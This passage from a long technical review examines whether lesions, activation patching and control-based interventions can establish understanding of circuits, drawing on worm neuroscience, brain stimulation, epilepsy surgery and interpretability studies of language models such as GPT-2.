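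An exact calculation requires testing every combination of parts, which soon becomes impractical, but researchers can instead average over a random sample of orderings of the parts. For 100 parts, 1,000 orderings still take up to 100,000 tests, which is feasible in a small artificial network but not in an animal. Permanent lesions also limit each animal to a few combinations, so Keinan and colleagues applied the method to temporary inactivation.

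The credits don't show how the neurons work together. Suppose another animal's flinch has a strength of 6, with *C* supplying 4 and *A* and *B* supplying 1 each. The shares are again 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, but this network has no redundancy, so silencing *A* always weakens the flinch. The credits also don't show whether *B* is a parallel route that fires all the time or a backup that fires only when *A* fails, because the same combinations produce a flinch in both cases and the table is identical. To find the smallest set of neurons whose silencing stops the flinch, we need the result for each combination as well as the average.

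### Many circuits that pass the same tests

If a network has several routes to the same output, a search for "the" circuit may return any of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations can pass the usual tests in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

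They first searched for circuits. They tried removing each possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all the test inputs. These circuits didn't have to be minimal, so some may differ only in idle parts, as {*A*, *B*, *C*} differs from {*A*, *C*} in the flinch circuit.

They then tried to describe each neuron in each circuit as a logic gate. The description is ambiguous even for a simple neuron. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation is the number of them that are 1. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, and if we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. Either description is acceptable if the later neurons can be described in a way that is consistent with it. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 acceptable descriptions.

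Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, by choosing an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They tried two ways of computing XOR:

- at least one input is 1, and the inputs are not both 1
- the first input is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't

The test for a match copied activations from one input to another and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons.

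As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for the algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit description. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

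These networks are tiny and compute only a few logic gates, while a language model does far more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar ambiguity in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw a sequence of unrelated words, then some filler, then the start of the same sequence, and had to supply the word that came next the first time. Makou and colleagues used five sets of words, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed. They ran ACDC three times on each model with each set, which gave 75 circuits.

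ACDC kept different connections for rare and common words, and more connections for rare ones, but much of this variation probably came from the search rather than from special mechanisms for rare words. Repeated searches within one frequency range also gave different circuits, and connections that ACDC had selected for only one range improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Copying internal activations between ranges also indicated that the models represented the words interchangeably.

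To check that their tests could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also trained six small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference. In the language models, the tests could still have missed advantages of roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, or differences between positions in the text.

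The way researchers score a circuit can hide such variation. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Makou and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their title. Circuits that work equally well on every range of words might still be different routes, as {*A*, *C*} and {*B*, *C*} are in the flinch circuit. Méloux and colleagues showed that two different algorithms can both pass tests based on copied activations. Makou and colleagues' results do support their more cautious claim that a difference in structure does not by itself show a difference in mechanism.

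### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues describe several possible responses to having many explanations of the same network. A pragmatist may not mind, as long as each explanation helps to predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. People who think understanding requires a single explanation could demand stricter tests, such as a causal justification for every part the explanation leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and it's hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good explanation. Others would look for an explanation that passes several kinds of test.

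Explanations of the same network can differ on which interventions would work, which matters to someone looking for the smallest one. Suppose we want the XOR network to compute OR instead, so that it also gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and we can only hold intermediate steps at fixed values. In the algorithm that checks for "at least one" and "not both", holding "not both" at true is enough. In the algorithm that checks for each input without the other, no such change works, because holding either step at true makes the output 1 even when both inputs are 0, and holding either at false only reduces the number of inputs that give 1.

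Both algorithms passed the same test in the same network, but someone who knew only the second would wrongly report that there was no solution. An explanation can therefore be correct about every intervention it describes and still leave out the smallest one.

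## Interventions that push a network outside its normal activity

An intervention at one site can disturb a network more than an intervention at two. Suppose neurons *X* and *Y* receive the same input, so their firing rates rise and fall together. Each rate ranges from 0 to 10 spikes a second, but the two never differ by more than 1. On a graph of *X*'s rate against *Y*'s, normal activity fills only a narrow band along the diagonal. If an experimenter drives *X* to 9 while *Y* stays at 2, each rate is within its normal range, but the combination is far outside the band.

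The rest of the brain may respond to this pair in a way it never otherwise does. Suppose a neuron *Z* fires only when *X* exceeds *Y* by more than 5, and *Z* can start a movement. *Z* is normally silent, but when the experimenter stimulates *X* alone, *Z* fires and the animal moves. The experimenter may wrongly conclude that *X* normally starts the movement. Raising both *X* and *Y* to 9 requires stimulating two sites, but produces a normal pattern and leaves *Z* silent.

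Neuroscientists use the term "neural manifold" for the set of activity patterns that can occur in a population of neurons, given constraints such as the neurons' connections and the animal's behaviour (Perich and Narain, *A neural manifold view of the brain*). A simpler name is the natural range.

Activation patching uses only values that real inputs have produced, but it can combine them in ways that no input does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case in which the natural patterns of two neurons fill a disc. If the disc is centred on (0, 0) and has a radius of 5, the points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both on its edge. Copying the first value of (5, 0) into (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The paper also shows that patching is certain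 to stay within the natural range only if the neurons' values can occur in every combination, which isn't the case for neurons that share inputs.

### Counting sites or measuring disturbance

Another example from Grant and colleagues shows how the two ways of ranking interventions can disagree. A network has four units, and its answer depends on whether

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

is positive or negative. The first two units always have equal values, so they cancel out and the answer depends on the other two. Suppose that *h*₃ and *h*₄ also always equal each other, but can vary independently of the first pair. One input produces the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), so *y* is 1. Another produces (3, 3, −1, −1), so *y* is −1. A researcher wants to change the first answer by copying values from the second input.

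| Units copied | Resulting pattern | *y* | Sites | Within the natural range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₂ | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 | no |
| *h*₃ and *h*₄ | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 | 2 | yes |
| all four | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 | 4 | yes |

Grant and colleagues work out the first row, and the others follow from the same formula. Copying *h*₂ needs the fewest sites, but it is the only option that leaves the natural range, and it changes the answer by a route the network never uses. The relevant measure is the distance between the new pattern and the nearest natural one. The size of the change doesn't reveal the problem, because copying *h*₂ moves the pattern a distance of only 2, while copying *h*₃ and *h*₄ moves it about 2.8.

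Copying all four units always produces a natural pattern but shows nothing about which units matter, so an intervention can't be judged only by how much it disturbs the network's activity. Grant and colleagues think pairs of units that cancel exactly are unlikely in practical models, though such pairs could arise when the inputs vary in only a few ways.

### Keeping to the brain's own patterns

In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) imagine a Martian studying a clock with a tool that can move any atom. To find out what a cogwheel does, the Martian has to turn all the wheel's atoms together, because pushing them one by one would only break it. They argue that experimenters should likewise change the activity of groups of neurons in the combinations in which they normally work.

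Random stimulation will rarely keep a network within its normal activity. If the activity of 100 neurons normally stays within a two-dimensional plane, a push in a random direction typically has about 14 per cent (the square root of 2/100) of its length along that plane. The rest of the push takes the neurons outside their natural range.

Jazayeri and Afraz explain that a perturbation's result is easier to interpret when the perturbation keeps activity within the natural range. If such a perturbation changes the behaviour as recordings predict, the chosen neurons include the ones that drive the behaviour, and the experimenter can try a smaller group. If it has no effect, either the neurons' activity is a by-product or other neurons must also change to alter the behaviour. If a perturbation outside the range has no effect, the experimenter learns very little, because the area may be irrelevant,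 the group may be too small, or the stimulation may have failed to reproduce the pattern that matters.

A double dissociation is weaker evidence when the stimulation produces abnormal activity. Suppose that exciting cell type *A* changes one behaviour but not another, and exciting type *B* does the reverse. *A* could still contribute to the second behaviour if the stimulation doesn't reproduce how *A* cells normally fire during that behaviour.

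Silencing can mislead in the same way. Jazayeri and Afraz cite an experiment in which silencing the premotor cortex on one side of a mouse's brain left the activity that prepares a particular movement just as selective as before. Silencing both sides badly disrupted that activity, even after allowing for the larger volume silenced. The two sides are tightly linked, and when only one was silenced, the other compensated.

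Stimulation can produce a more natural pattern of activity when similar neurons lie together. In area MT of the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons prefer the same direction of motion and their activity tends to rise and fall together, so even a crude electrode that excites them all produces a roughly natural pattern. Salzman and Newsome used this arrangement to show that MT has a causal role in seeing motion.

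Znamenskiy and Zador compared broad and targeted perturbations in an experiment on hearing in rats, which Jazayeri and Afraz also describe. Perturbing the auditory cortex as a whole made the rats worse at telling sounds apart. Stimulating only its projections to the striatum, a deeper area, shifted the rats' choices in the direction predicted by the stimulated neurons' preferred sound frequencies. This fits the argument, but the experimenters matched a pathway and its preferred frequencies and did not replay recorded activity. The two perturbations also reached different neurons, so naturalness alone may not explain the difference in results. The review *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes stimulation with patterns within the natural range as an emerging challenge.

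Most brain stimulation probably pushes neural activity outside its normal range. The study *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* used altered pictures to depict how stimulating about one cubic millimetre of a high-level visual area changes what an animal sees. A scoring program rated only 3 of 20 pictures as natural, and in one natural-looking picture, a dog had stuck out its tongue. The researchers infer that the stimulation usually forced the area into an unnatural state, but the program judged the pictures, not the neural activity.

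A pattern that is natural in itself can still occur at the wrong moment, because neural activity normally moves through its range in particular directions. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests that extra spikes induced in a single neuron would typically be unnatural in this sense, even though only one site has changed. Even a perfect pattern in the chosen neurons is unnatural in relation to the rest of the brain, because the experimenter has broken the usual link between those neurons and the others.

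### A patch that works through an idle unit

Researchers who study language models often patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of activations, because a model may spread one piece of information over many neurons. To patch the sum of two units, for example, they set the sum to the value it had on another input and leave the difference between the units unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the patched units normally have no effect on it.

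Their simplest network copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units. The first and third hold *x*, and the second always holds 0. The output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃.

The first unit is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning its activity never changes, so only the third carries the signal.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden pattern is (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ from a run in which the input was 5. The patch raises the sum from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ at 1, so *h*₁ becomes 3 and *h*₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed the input to 5. But copying both units in full gives the pattern (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The disconnected unit, *h*₁, has different values for the two inputs, and patching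 the sum passes part of that difference to the dormant unit, *h*₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where later heads use information about which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream (the model's running total) at the same layer. Then they removed the part of each direction that they considered disconnected, and also tried patching the whole activation.

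| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: direction without disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Running total: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Running total: direction without disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Running total: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

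In the MLP, patching the direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation that contained it, and patching the whole activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. In the running total, all three patches had similar effects, which suggests that the model uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

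MLPs can have many such directions. This one has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity are disconnected from its output.

The same mechanism may explain why other researchers could change a fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by editing the weights of layers that did not seem to store it. In a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits with changes along a single direction. These changes almost completely stopped working without their disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

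### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion also rules out good explanations. In the three-unit network, *h*₃ clearly carries the signal. But raising *h*₃ by 2 and lowering *h*₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the *h*₃ direction counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output only to 1.8.

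That figure depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to a length of 1 before patching, as Makelov and colleagues do. Rescaling produces the pattern (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so *h*₃ passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make it look more illusory. The direction *h*₁ + *h*₂ also passes, because its remainder points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in their toy network, since one can redescribe the hidden units so that *h*₁ + *h*₂ takes the place of *h*₃.

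Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, whereas they had switched about 85 per cent in another study, so they treat this as a null result. They point out that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the difference halves but the answer stays the same. GPT-2's average logit difference, however, was about 3.5, much larger than in that example. A fall of 46.7 per cent from there reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a considerable effect for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer.

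Their criticism of an experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction could have fit only that pair. The experiment on names avoids this problem because the test sentences used different names and wording from the training sentences.

Both sides expect such directions to be common in MLPs, but they disagree about what a successful patch shows. The results from the whole MLP and from random weights support Makelov and colleagues' practical point that changing the output by patching a direction isn't enough to show that the model normally uses it. A researcher can at least check whether patching the whole component has a similar effect.

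### Harmless and misleading departures

Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it falls outside the natural range for the result it is meant to produce. They tested three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search, on language models. All three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural activations differed from each other.

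Divergence from normal activity can be harmless. Suppose one input gives two units the values (1, 2), another gives them (5, 8), and later layers respond only to whether the second value is positive. Copying that value from the first input into the second gives (5, 2), which never occurs normally, but the output stays the same because 2 and 8 are both positive. The patch correctly shows that the difference between 2 and 8 doesn't affect the output, but it could still mislead someone studying the calculations in between. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmless can depend on the claim being made.

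Such an intervention becomes misleading when it activates a hidden pathway, like neuron *Z* in the opening example. Grant and colleagues built a small network that outputs *A* for the patterns (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and *B* for (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of its later units fires only if the first two values add up to more than the last two, which happens for none of the four patterns. To turn *B* into *A*, they added the average *A* pattern minus the average *B* pattern, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first *B* pattern became (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit fired because 1 is greater than 0.5. The network output *A* as intended, but only because of a unit that no real *A* pattern activates.

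As a check, Grant and colleagues moved the altered pattern to the nearest mixture of real *A* patterns, and the network no longer answered *A*. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the original change. But an average of natural patterns may itself be unnatural. Here the mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), lies halfway between the two *A* patterns, and the network doesn't answer *A* there. The check also undoes the change to the second *B* pattern, even though that pattern had become *A* through a unit that real *A* patterns do use.

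A divergent patch can also cause unintended behavior in untested contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, *C*, and a signal that represents the context. The network normally produces *C* only when the signal exceeds 1.25, but the patch lowers that threshold to 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with signals below 0.75 would see the intended answer every time. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence and trying patches in varied contexts.

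### Training patches to stay natural

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty while training the direction. If a patch should produce a pattern that represents "small" and "red", they average natural patterns with both properties and penalise the patched pattern for its distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. The existing data contained few suitable natural patterns, so they generated extra inputs.

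They then tried a version that penalises only the dimensions thought to matter, in a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes. Training with this penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007, against 0.032 for ordinary training, and both methods were more than 99 per cent accurate. The penalty helped more when they trained a direction on one group of classes and tested it on another. Directions with less divergence during training were more accurate on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

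This is useful evidence that divergence can predict which patches will fail elsewhere, but it comes from a very simple setting. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that less divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The method also requires researchers to know which properties each natural pattern represents. Its targets are averages, which can be unnatural, as the network with *A* and *B* showed.

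### What unnatural interventions can reveal

An intervention outside the natural range still shows what a network does in that state. In the three-unit network, setting *h*₂ to 2 adds 4 to the output. Wu and colleagues would therefore count well-supported examples of the effect as evidence of latent causal structure. Woodward's view of explanation supports this position.

In brains, an unnatural intervention can reveal more than a natural one. Jazayeri and Afraz argue that if it still controls a behaviour precisely, the features of normal activity that it ignored may not matter for that behaviour. When Long and Fee cooled HVC, an area of the zebra finch's brain, they slowed its activity to an unnatural pace. The bird's song slowed too but kept its overall form, which showed that HVC controls the song's speed. Strong stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes animals look towards a spot,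 although people describe the flash it produces as unfamiliar, so turning the eyes evidently doesn't require the complete natural pattern of activity.

These results are easy to interpret partly because researchers already knew a lot about normal activity in both areas. Jazayeri and Afraz illustrate why such knowledge matters with an experiment in which stimulating the retina at about the width of a single cone cell produced a wide range of colours, including some that people had never seen. The finding is valuable to scientists who know that colour vision depends on three types of cone, but someone who began with such experiments might have missed that principle.

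Gurushankar and Grover's definition places no limit on how unnatural an intervention may be. Because a target covers every input, their test would reject a patch that gives the wrong answer in some untested context, but it would accept one that works through a hidden pathway, as long as the output is always right. Such an intervention may be acceptable to a surgeon who wants to stop a symptom, but it could mislead a scientist about which neurons normally produce that symptom.

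## Control as evidence of understanding

Gurushankar and Grover suggest that neuroscientists might certify their understanding of a circuit by demonstrating control over it. They cite the philosopher Carl Craver, who distinguishes models that only describe a phenomenon from models that explain it, and expects an explanatory model to allow some control.

Control can certify understanding only if two claims hold. The first is that anyone who understands a circuit can say how to steer it with few interventions. The second is the converse, that anyone who can steer a circuit this way must understand it. Either claim could be true without the other. An electrician with a house's wiring diagram can find the fuse for any room, but someone who has learnt which fuse to pull can turn off the kitchen lights without knowing how the house is wired.

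### Predicting which neurons a worm needs

Control theory, a branch of engineering, defines precisely what it means to steer a system to a chosen state. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) applied it to the nematode worm, which backs away from a gentle touch near its head and moves forward when touched near its tail. They asked how well the touch-sensing neurons can control the muscles, and which other neurons that control depends on.

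Their model has 279 neurons and 95 muscles, and follows the equations

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu* and *y* = *Cx*.

Here *x* is the activity of every neuron and muscle, *A* contains the connections between them, *u* is the set of signals from outside, *B* specifies which neurons receive those signals, and *C* picks out the muscles. The muscles are controllable if some choice of *u* can bring *y* to any combination of values.

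A signal that reaches a muscle doesn't necessarily control it. Controlling two muscles independently takes two independent signals. Suppose one neuron drives two muscles, with a connection of strength 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The second muscle's activity always changes twice as much as the first's, so the worm can't contract either one alone.

Yan and colleagues calculated that the intact worm can control 89 of its 95 muscles independently. They then removed each of the 103 classes of neuron from the model, one at a time, and nine of the removals reduced that number. Earlier work had linked eight of these classes to movement. The ninth was a single neuron, PDB, one of five motor neurons that bring independent signals to a group of seven muscles. Without PDB, signals still reach all seven muscles, but through only four neurons, so the worm can control only four of those muscles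 independently.

To test the prediction, the researchers destroyed PDB with a laser in 43 worms and put 35 others through a mock procedure. Worms normally make their deepest turns towards the belly. The mock-treated worms did so in 81.9 per cent of deep turns, but the worms without PDB did so in only 63.8 per cent. (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018), in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework*, a review by the same team, give slightly different figures of 86 and 66 per cent.)

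A second prediction was that losing any one of the motor neurons DD04 to DD06 would reduce the number of controllable muscles, while losing any one of the similar neurons DD01 to DD03 would not. This is because, in the model, DD01 to DD03 serve a part of the body where 27 neurons carry signals to 16 muscles, while DD04 to DD06 serve a part where 13 neurons supply 15 muscles. Yan and colleagues tested four of the six neurons, destroying one in each worm. Losing DD04 or DD05 reduced the movement of the tail, while losing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect.

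Random guessing would be right about all four of these neurons one time in 16, so the result is good evidence for the model, though not overwhelming. The prediction about PDB is less impressive because PDB connects directly to two muscles, and a biologist might have guessed that it affects movement. DD02 and DD03 are the only neurons the researchers destroyed that the model calls unimportant, so we don't know how often losing such a neuron would change how a worm moves.

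More importantly, Towlson and colleagues did not steer a worm. They distinguish working out how a brain controls its own behaviour, which their method addresses, from designing a perturbation that drives the brain to a desired state. The method doesn't account for how strong connections are or whether they excite or inhibit, so it can't identify the signal that would make a worm turn towards its back. They also say that it doesn't reveal the precise role of a neuron like PDB. From little more than the wiring, the researchers could predict where damage would impair control, but not how to produce a chosen movement.

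### The limits of linear control theory

The equations above are linear, so doubling every signal doubles every response, which isn't true of real neurons. Yan and colleagues defend the simplification with a mathematical proof that if the linear version of a system is controllable along some path, so is the nonlinear system it approximates. But when they predict the effects of damage, they infer a loss of control in the worm from a loss of control in the linear model, which requires the reverse implication. Towlson and colleagues acknowledge that when the linear system isn't controllable, the real one may or may not be. They rely on the laser experiments to show that the method is useful.

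The wiring diagram is also incomplete. Nobody had fully reconstructed the neurons on the worm's dorsal side, where the DD neurons meet the muscles, so in the diagram incompletely reconstructed neurons have the average number of connections for their class. The predictions about muscle control mostly held when the researchers deleted up to 14 per cent of the weak connections at random. This suggests that the predictions can tolerate scattered errors, but it is weaker evidence that they can tolerate a systematic error in one part of the body. When Towlson and colleagues left out the electrical connections between neurons, which their equations describe poorly, they reproduced all the original predictions and made several new ones. Two of the newly predicted neurons, AVJ and PVR, had no known role in movement, which makes them good candidates for another test.

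Researchers have also applied linear control theory to the human brain, usually modelling a few hundred regions instead of individual neurons. Gu and colleagues proposed scoring each region by its "controllability", calculated from scans of the fibres that connect the regions. *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2017) objects that, in networks like these, the energy needed to control the whole network from one region grows exponentially with the number of regions. If each extra region doubled the energy, adding a hundred would multiply it by about 10³⁰. A brain could then be controllable from one region in theory, but not with any safe stimulus.

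A follow-up, *Brain Controllability* (2019), reports that properly built null models (artificial networks used for comparison) have the same controllability profiles as real brains. Researchers may therefore learn little about a particular brain from a high controllability score. The follow-up also argues that they should check whether controllability predicts anything that simpler network measures don't.

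This criticism doesn't rule out practical uses. *Towards a Network Control Theory of Electroconvulsive Therapy Response* (2021) presents a framework that uses a patient's brain network to predict how well they will respond to electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure. The paper states that its model, like those in virtually all such work, is linear and noise-free. Predicting who will benefit would not show that anyone can steer the brain to a chosen state. Researchers also can't simply switch to a nonlinear theory. According to *The physics of brain network structure, function, and control* (2018), mathematicians concluded decades ago that no equally strong and general results exist for nonlinear systems, although weaker ones do, for example near a stable state.

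### Rehearsing epilepsy surgery

Surgeons treat some cases of drug-resistant epilepsy by removing the tissue they believe starts or spreads the seizures. In a virtual resection, researchers remove the same tissue from a computer model of the patient's brain and see what changes. Kini, Bernabei and colleagues (2019) developed one version in *Virtual resection predicts surgical outcome for drug-resistant epilepsy*. The team compared the model with the known outcomes of 28 patients, according to Penn Medicine's *mapping epileptic networks with virtual cortical resection*. Brian Litt, who led the work, says the model accurately identified good places to treat.

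*Data-driven method to infer the seizure propagation patterns in an epileptic brain* explains the reasoning behind such comparisons and applies it to 18 patients. The researchers fit a model to a patient's recorded seizures, then remove from the model the regions that the surgeon removed. If the model is good, the simulated seizures should stop when the real surgery worked and continue when it failed.

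Not every model predicts the outcome of an intervention convincingly. *The role of epidemic spreading in seizure dynamics and epilepsy surgery* simulated seizures as an infection spreading between brain regions. Virtual surgery reduced the spread in every patient. The reduction was larger in patients who became seizure-free after their actual surgery, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The average area under the curve was 0.691, so given one patient who became seizure-free and one who didn't, the model would rank them correctly about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

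These comparisons test whether a model predicts the effect of a past operation, but they don't test whether a smaller one would have worked, which is the question in the 2021 definition. Physics World describes another set of models, the Virtual Epileptic Patient, that could be used to find the fewest regions to treat. For one patient, the team simulated both the removal of two regions her clinicians had identified and the operation she actually had. Both simulations predicted fewer seizures but not a complete cure. The prediction for her actual operation was right, but nobody can check the other one because the surgery can't be undone. Stronger evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned some patients to the smaller operation a model recommends, if doctors considered that safe.

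### Treatment without an agreed explanation

Deep brain stimulation is a clear case of control without full understanding. To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons often implant electrodes that deliver about 130 pulses of current a second to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Tremor and stiffness improve markedly in many patients, but researchers still disagree about why. Destroying tissue in the same circuit can also relieve the symptoms, which suggests that stimulation works by silencing the nucleus. However, the current also excites fibres that leave the nucleus, and some researchers think it helps by overriding an abnormal rhythm further along the circuit.

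Surgeons have also implanted electrodes in the reward network, and Venkatesh and colleagues remark that even a weak understanding of this circuit is motivating such operations.

Clinicians use one electrode on each side of the brain to reach a result they have chosen, which is a small intervention if we count sites. Under the 2021 definition, though, this wouldn't count as reverse engineering the circuit, because they adjust the current by trial and error, which the definition limits, and can't show that no smaller intervention would work. These requirements are reasonable, and they are needed because steering one behaviour from one or two sites doesn't show understanding.

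### Can recordings show where to intervene?

Between a complete wiring diagram and pure trial and error, a researcher might use recordings to choose where to intervene. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this idea when they tried to reduce bias in artificial networks. They call the information they track a message, *M*, such as whether a person is male or female. For a neuron *V* with activation *X*(*V*), they define the flow of information about the message as

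*F*ₘ(*V*) = max *I*(*M*; *X*(*V*) | *X*(*V*′)),

where *V*′ can be any set of neurons in the same layer, including none. The quantity *I* is the number of bits that *V*'s activation adds about *M* for someone who already knows the activations in *V*′. Taking the maximum includes signals that are informative only in combination, like the XOR in the network-coding example. A connection's flow is its neuron's flow multiplied by the size of the connection's weight.

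They estimate these quantities by training a separate classifier to guess the message from the activations. If the message's two values are equally common, a classifier that is right half the time shows no information about the message, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time shows that the activations carry at least 0.53 bits.

No theorem guarantees that such a measure will identify good places to intervene. Two counterexamples, the neuron with zero outgoing weights and the neuron that gates the message, show how it can fail. The question was whether it would fail in the same ways in networks trained on data.

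Venkatesh and colleagues used three datasets and trained 100 networks, with different starting weights, for each analysis:

- **Artificial data.** Two of the three input features were biased by the protected attribute. The network had three hidden neurons.
- **The 1994 US census.** The network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex. The researchers selected the data so that two-thirds of the men but only one-third of the women had high incomes. They used a network with three hidden neurons and another with six.
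- **Handwritten digits.** The network distinguished 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. It had five hidden layers of six neurons.

They measured bias by how much the network's answer revealed about the protected attribute. They then deleted one connection at a time and compared the change in bias with how much information about that attribute had flowed through the connection. In the table, a negative correlation means that deleting connections with more flow reduced bias more.

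| Network | First layer analysed | Last layer analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Census, three hidden neurons | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Census, six hidden neurons | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Digits | −0.04 | +0.12 |

Even the strongest correlation here, −0.62, accounts for only about 38 per cent of the variation between connections. The final layers have two output neurons that carry the same information, so deleting a connection to one leaves the other intact. In the digit network, the flow barely predicted the effect of deleting a single connection. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that no single connection matters much in a network of that size. If so, this would be a serious limitation in a brain, which has far more connections.

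The method did better when they changed several connections gradually. They ranked neurons and connections by the ratio of their information about the protected attribute to their information about the correct answer, then weakened the highest-ranked ones. On the artificial data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by only 2. When they reversed the ranking, accuracy eventually fell and bias rose. They suspect that biased connections had taken over from the accurate ones, which would be another case of redundancy. On the census data, weakening neurons and connections at random gave results between those of the two rankings.

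The results show that, in small networks, recordings can help identify changes that reduce bias more than random changes do. Venkatesh and colleagues see this as a way to choose candidates for experiments on brains, where interventions can be combined in an enormous number of ways and some are irreversible. But they assumed noiseless recordings, and they changed a preset number of neurons or connections without looking for the smallest sufficient set. The ranking also doesn't explain how the network predicts who earns more than $50,000, so someone could use it to reduce bias while knowing very little about how the network makes that prediction.

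### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers who edit facts in language models also want to know where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether researchers can find out using a method called causal tracing. A researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", adds noise to its representation of "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer's activations brings back the answer "Paris", that layer seems to hold the fact.

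Hase and colleagues found that tracing gave almost no guidance on which layer's weights were best to edit. The success of an edit depended heavily on the choice of layer, and once that choice was known, adding the tracing results hardly improved predictions of success. They could also change facts by editing layers that tracing had not identified.

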